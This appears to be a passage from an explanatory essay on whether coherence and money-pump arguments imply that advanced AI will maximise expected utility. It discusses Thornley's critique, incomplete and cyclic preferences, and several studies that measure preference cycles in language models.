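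| Savage's theorem and the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem | Similar results from other axioms; Savage also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences | They don't mention dominated strategies either |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent will accept bets that together guarantee a loss if its degrees of belief break the laws of probability | They restrict beliefs, not preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain axioms behave like probabilities | It is about beliefs and doesn't mention losses |
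| The complete class theorem | A policy for acting on observations is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probabilities above zero | It assumes complete and transitive preferences from the start |

Omohundro claimed in 2007 to derive expected utility from avoiding losses alone. Thornley replies that Omohundro overlooked the completeness assumption, and so treated a ranking without cycles as transitive.

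Money-pump arguments do connect preferences with losses, but Thornley doesn't count them as theorems because they need substantive assumptions about how the agent chooses. Gustafsson also uses them to argue that rationality requires agents to satisfy the axioms, while the argument about AI predicts that advanced systems will satisfy them. Even if Gustafsson is right, someone could build a capable machine that violates the axioms.

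Thornley concedes more about cycles than his title suggests. When Yudkowsky pressed him, he answered that the money pump establishes acyclicity but not the transitivity that expected utility needs. We can state the point about cycles as a small theorem. Suppose the customer has a fixed price for every swap, positive if he would pay for it and negative if someone would have to pay him. If no round of swaps costs him money overall, he can't be willing to pay for all three swaps in a cycle, because three positive prices add up to a loss.

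The concession depends on what the agent's preferences rank. Thornley imagines an agent that pays to trade vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. If it cares about flavours, it is pursuing a dominated strategy and has a reason to change. If it cares about sequences of trades, it may be getting what it wants. We have to know which it cares about to predict what it will do, but the argument was supposed to let us predict that without knowing.

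### Agents that cannot compare

Thornley is mainly concerned with incomplete preferences. Suppose an agent cannot compare a Fabergé egg with a lost wedding album, and adding a dollar to the egg or taking one away doesn't give the agent a preference. Thornley calls this a preferential gap rather than indifference.

An agent with a gap between the egg and the album might trade the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg less a dollar. It would end up with something worse than it started with, though its preferences didn't require either trade. Thornley says the agent can avoid this by never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Having given up the egg, it will refuse the egg less a dollar and keep the album.

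He also argues that the rule never makes the agent act against a preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it foresees the offers. Suppose the agent turned down X to reach a choice between Y and Z, and the rule now excludes Y because the agent likes Y less than X. If the agent preferred Y to Z, then by transitivity it would like Z less than X too. But it would not have turned down X if it liked both Y and Z less.

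This proof fails for cyclic preferences. Once the pizza customer gives up mushrooms for pineapple, the rule forbids him to take onions later, because he likes onions less than mushrooms. He keeps the pineapple and avoids trading all the way around the cycle, but he has to refuse onions, which he prefers to pineapple. So an agent with gaps in its preferences can follow the rule without overriding any of them, while an agent with a cycle has to override one, as the academic did when she resolved to keep her contract.

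Gustafsson has a money pump for incomplete preferences in which the agent's preferences force every step, but it relies on Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that rational agents ignore options they can no longer reach. Thornley replies that the argument about AI would need a prediction that advanced systems will in fact ignore those options. Any system that follows Thornley's rule is a counterexample to that prediction.

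A commenter pointed out that an agent following the rule might swap X for a gamble, lose, and then refuse a slightly worse version of X, even though it would be better than what the agent now has. Thornley agreed to apply the rule only when the agent has learned nothing new in the meantime. The rule also depends only on past choices. Suppose the agent could trade the egg for the album and then the album for the egg plus a dollar. The rule allows it to keep the egg at the start and miss the dollar. To avoid that, the agent must also compare whole plans and reject any whose result it likes less than another's.

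### Replies to Thornley

Some readers objected to the title of Thornley's post. Adele Lopez preferred Yudkowsky's broader definition, on which a coherence theorem shows that an agent has some kind of coherence if it avoids some kind of self-defeating behaviour. Thornley replied that coherence theorems may exist under that definition but don't establish that advanced AI will maximise expected utility.

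Charlie Steiner made a more substantial objection. An agent that follows Thornley's rule may have gaps in its preferences, but once it has chosen the album over the egg, it acts as if it had valued them equally all along. Lucius Bushnaq added that decision theory is about an agent's behaviour, not how it works inside. Thornley replied that each choice settles only a few comparisons. After enough varied choices the agent would have to act as if its preferences were complete, but this might take a very long time or never happen, which matters to anyone trying to predict its next decision.

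Yudkowsky asked for a concrete case of an agent that is incoherent but not dominated. He ruled out a rock, which can't be exploited because it wants nothing. He also counted an agent as dominated if it passes up free money, even if nobody takes money from it. Thornley's agent with the egg and the album meets this challenge if it compares whole plans, since it can then avoid both kinds of loss and still have gaps in its preferences.

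Thornley conceded more about transitivity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but has a gap between A and C. Offered A or C, it may take C, then pay a penny to swap C for B and another to swap B for A. It could have taken A at the start and kept both pennies. An agent that foresaw the later offers would take A immediately. But Thornley said he had become less sure we should assume such foresight when predicting what AI systems will do, and without it we may have some reason to expect transitive preferences. He also mentioned that a paper the philosopher Adam Bales was then writing raised considerations on the other side.

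A deployed system with cyclic preferences will often not know what offer comes next, and then even the simple pizza scheme can work on it, as a similar scheme did on the voucher holder. But ignorance can also cost an agent with a utility function money, so such losses distinguish coherent agents from incoherent ones less clearly.

### Pressure without a guarantee

The AI researcher Katja Grace defends a weaker claim in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. Agents that don't maximise expected utility will do worse by their own standards in some situations, though these may never arise. The prospect of such losses pushes agents toward coherence but doesn't guarantee that they become coherent.

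An agent might have its own reason to remove a cycle from its preferences. If the pizza customer considers all three toppings before ordering, he settles on pineapple over mushrooms, switches to onions, switches back to mushrooms, and never orders. This wastes his time even if nobody charges him for switching. An agent that noticed this loop could rank the three toppings equally and move on. But it could also keep its preferences and follow a rule against considering the same option twice, so the wasted time doesn't show that a reflective agent must remove the cycle.

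Other agents might also push an AI toward coherence. One commenter on Thornley's post finds money pumps convincing as claims about what an agent needs to survive among others who would exploit it. Another doubts that this applies to AI. This commenter thinks a hostile environment may have made humans partly coherent, but sees no similar selection acting on AI systems, unless they change themselves because they expect others to try to exploit them.

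In reply, the first commenter considered an agent with cyclic preferences about being near apples, bananas and carrots. If it finds all three in one room, it may walk between them forever, losing time and energy even if no one exploits it. Yet the commenter conceded that we could describe the agent as enjoying the walking and giving up time and energy for it. He also suggested that such an agent is less worrying because it competes less with us for resources.

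His example shows that pressure toward coherence can exist without an adversary, but only if somebody or something responds to the waste. A developer who trained the agent to finish tasks quickly would penalise it for walking in circles. This would tend to remove cycles that slowed the agent down in training, but might leave others. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes applying pressure more directly, by training models to satisfy the axioms of consistent belief and choice, including a condition that economists use to find cycles in shopping records. The proposal keeps other training signals because a model's beliefs and preferences can be perfectly consistent and still be terrible.

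### Counting cycles in language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models for cyclic preferences. They gave the models pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%, and the models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times and combined the answers from both orders of the options. They then sampled sets of three outcomes and estimated how often the preferences formed a cycle.

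The rate fell sharply as models became more capable, and was below 1% for the largest. Tossing a coin for every pair would give 25%. Mazeika and colleagues also fitted a model in which each outcome's utility varies randomly around an average. It predicted the choices of larger language models better than those of smaller ones. They conclude that coherent value systems emerge as language models grow.

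In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue that the remaining inconsistencies are not just noise around one ranking. They asked seven models to compare 50 items in each of four areas: jokes, people whom a runaway car might hit, city populations, and the half-lives of isotopes. In the car cases, one model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

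Their main test uses a stricter condition than the absence of cycles. If a model chooses x over y and y over z at least half the time, it must choose x over z at least as often as it makes either of those choices. Nearly every combination of model and task failed this test. When the researchers kept the wording and order of the questions fixed, the violations remained significant in every combination.

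*Utility Engineering* uses a model that can fail this condition, so the result is only weak evidence against the paper. The condition holds if every option's utility has the same kind of random variation, but the model lets the variation differ. Suppose x and y have average utilities of 2 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, and z has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. The model then predicts x over y 92% of the time, y over z 63%, and x over z only 74%. These choices fail the condition without forming a cycle. The athlete case is stronger evidence, because no single set of average utilities can produce those majorities unless they are a sampling accident.

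Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model switches between several transitive rankings, like the adviser whose favourite meeting place depended on the day of the week. Such mixtures often predicted choices better than a single ranking did. The researchers think the rankings may reflect different values in the training data. But it took the equivalent of nearly five rankings to describe how one model compared city populations, which is a factual matter. At least in that case, the extra rankings seem more likely to describe patterns of error than different values.

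### How averaging can hide cycles

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral wrongs was worse. The wrongs were of seven kinds, such as causing physical harm or betraying a group. The researchers read the probability of each answer directly from the model, before it had produced any reasoning. They used six levels of severity and presented each pair in both orders, giving 12 sets of choices for each model and 60 in all.

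In 36 sets (60%), one ranking agreed with every majority choice. In only eight sets (13%) did the choices follow a ranking at least 90% of the time for every pair. A mixture of rankings could account for the choices in 13 sets (22%). Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or how the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one case, physical harm went from the worst kind of wrong to the second least bad.

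Averaging each model's answers over all 12 sets gave four of the five models in Wasson and colleagues' study a clear ranking, and the four rankings were nearly the same. For three of these models, the average ranking matched none of the individual sets. An average can therefore be transitive even when the answers behind it are not. This is a reason for caution about *Utility Engineering*, which combines answers from both orders of the options before checking for cycles.

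The two studies' results are closer than their percentages make them appear. Seven kinds of wrong make 35 sets of three, and a single cycle among them rules out a ranking. If each set of three had an independent 1.5% chance of being a cycle, about 41% of sets of seven would contain at least one, close to the 40% that failed. This comparison is only rough, because real cycles are not independent and the studies used different models. The fifth model, Llama 4, was much less consistent, with 11 of its 35 sets of three cyclic even after averaging, slightly more than coin tosses would produce on average.

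Cycles also appear when models judge the quality of answers. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. We can't compare these figures directly with the rate below 1%, because they leave out sets in which the same answer won the first two comparisons, where a cycle was no longer possible. A model that judges answers inconsistently may still have consistent preferences about what happens in the world.

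### What a low rate leaves open

A cycle rate below 1% is good evidence that a model's answers are far from random and that a single ranking fits most of them. It doesn't show that the model has values, because a program that always chose the option that comes first alphabetically would never produce a cycle either.

A low rate of cycles doesn't rule out exploitation either. There are more than 20 million ways to choose three outcomes from 500, so even a rate of 0.1% would leave over 20,000 cycles, and a trader needs only one to exploit the model. Stated choices may also differ from what a model does when it has more freedom. In open-ended questions, the largest models in *Utility Engineering* named the option they had given the highest utility only a little over 60% of the time.

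The rate is even weaker evidence about completeness, the condition that Thornley disputes. An agent that is indifferent between many options can still have complete preferences, though Mazeika and colleagues take greater decisiveness as a sign of completeness. They also found that GPT-4o chose $10,000 over a car and the car over $1,000, but picked whichever option came first when the choice was between the car and $3,000. They interpret this last result as indifference, and show that treating such cases as ties makes a utility function fit much better.

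Thornley's test would be to change the sum slightly. If GPT-4o is indifferent between the car and $3,000, it should choose the money at $3,100 and the car at $2,900, whichever option comes first. If its choice still depends on the order at both prices, its preferences have a gap. A trader who controlled the order could then buy the car from it for $2,900 and sell it back for $3,100, even though it has no preference cycle. Whether the trick would work twice depends on whether the model has a record of the first sale and how that record affects its choices. We can't learn this by asking it questions one at a time.
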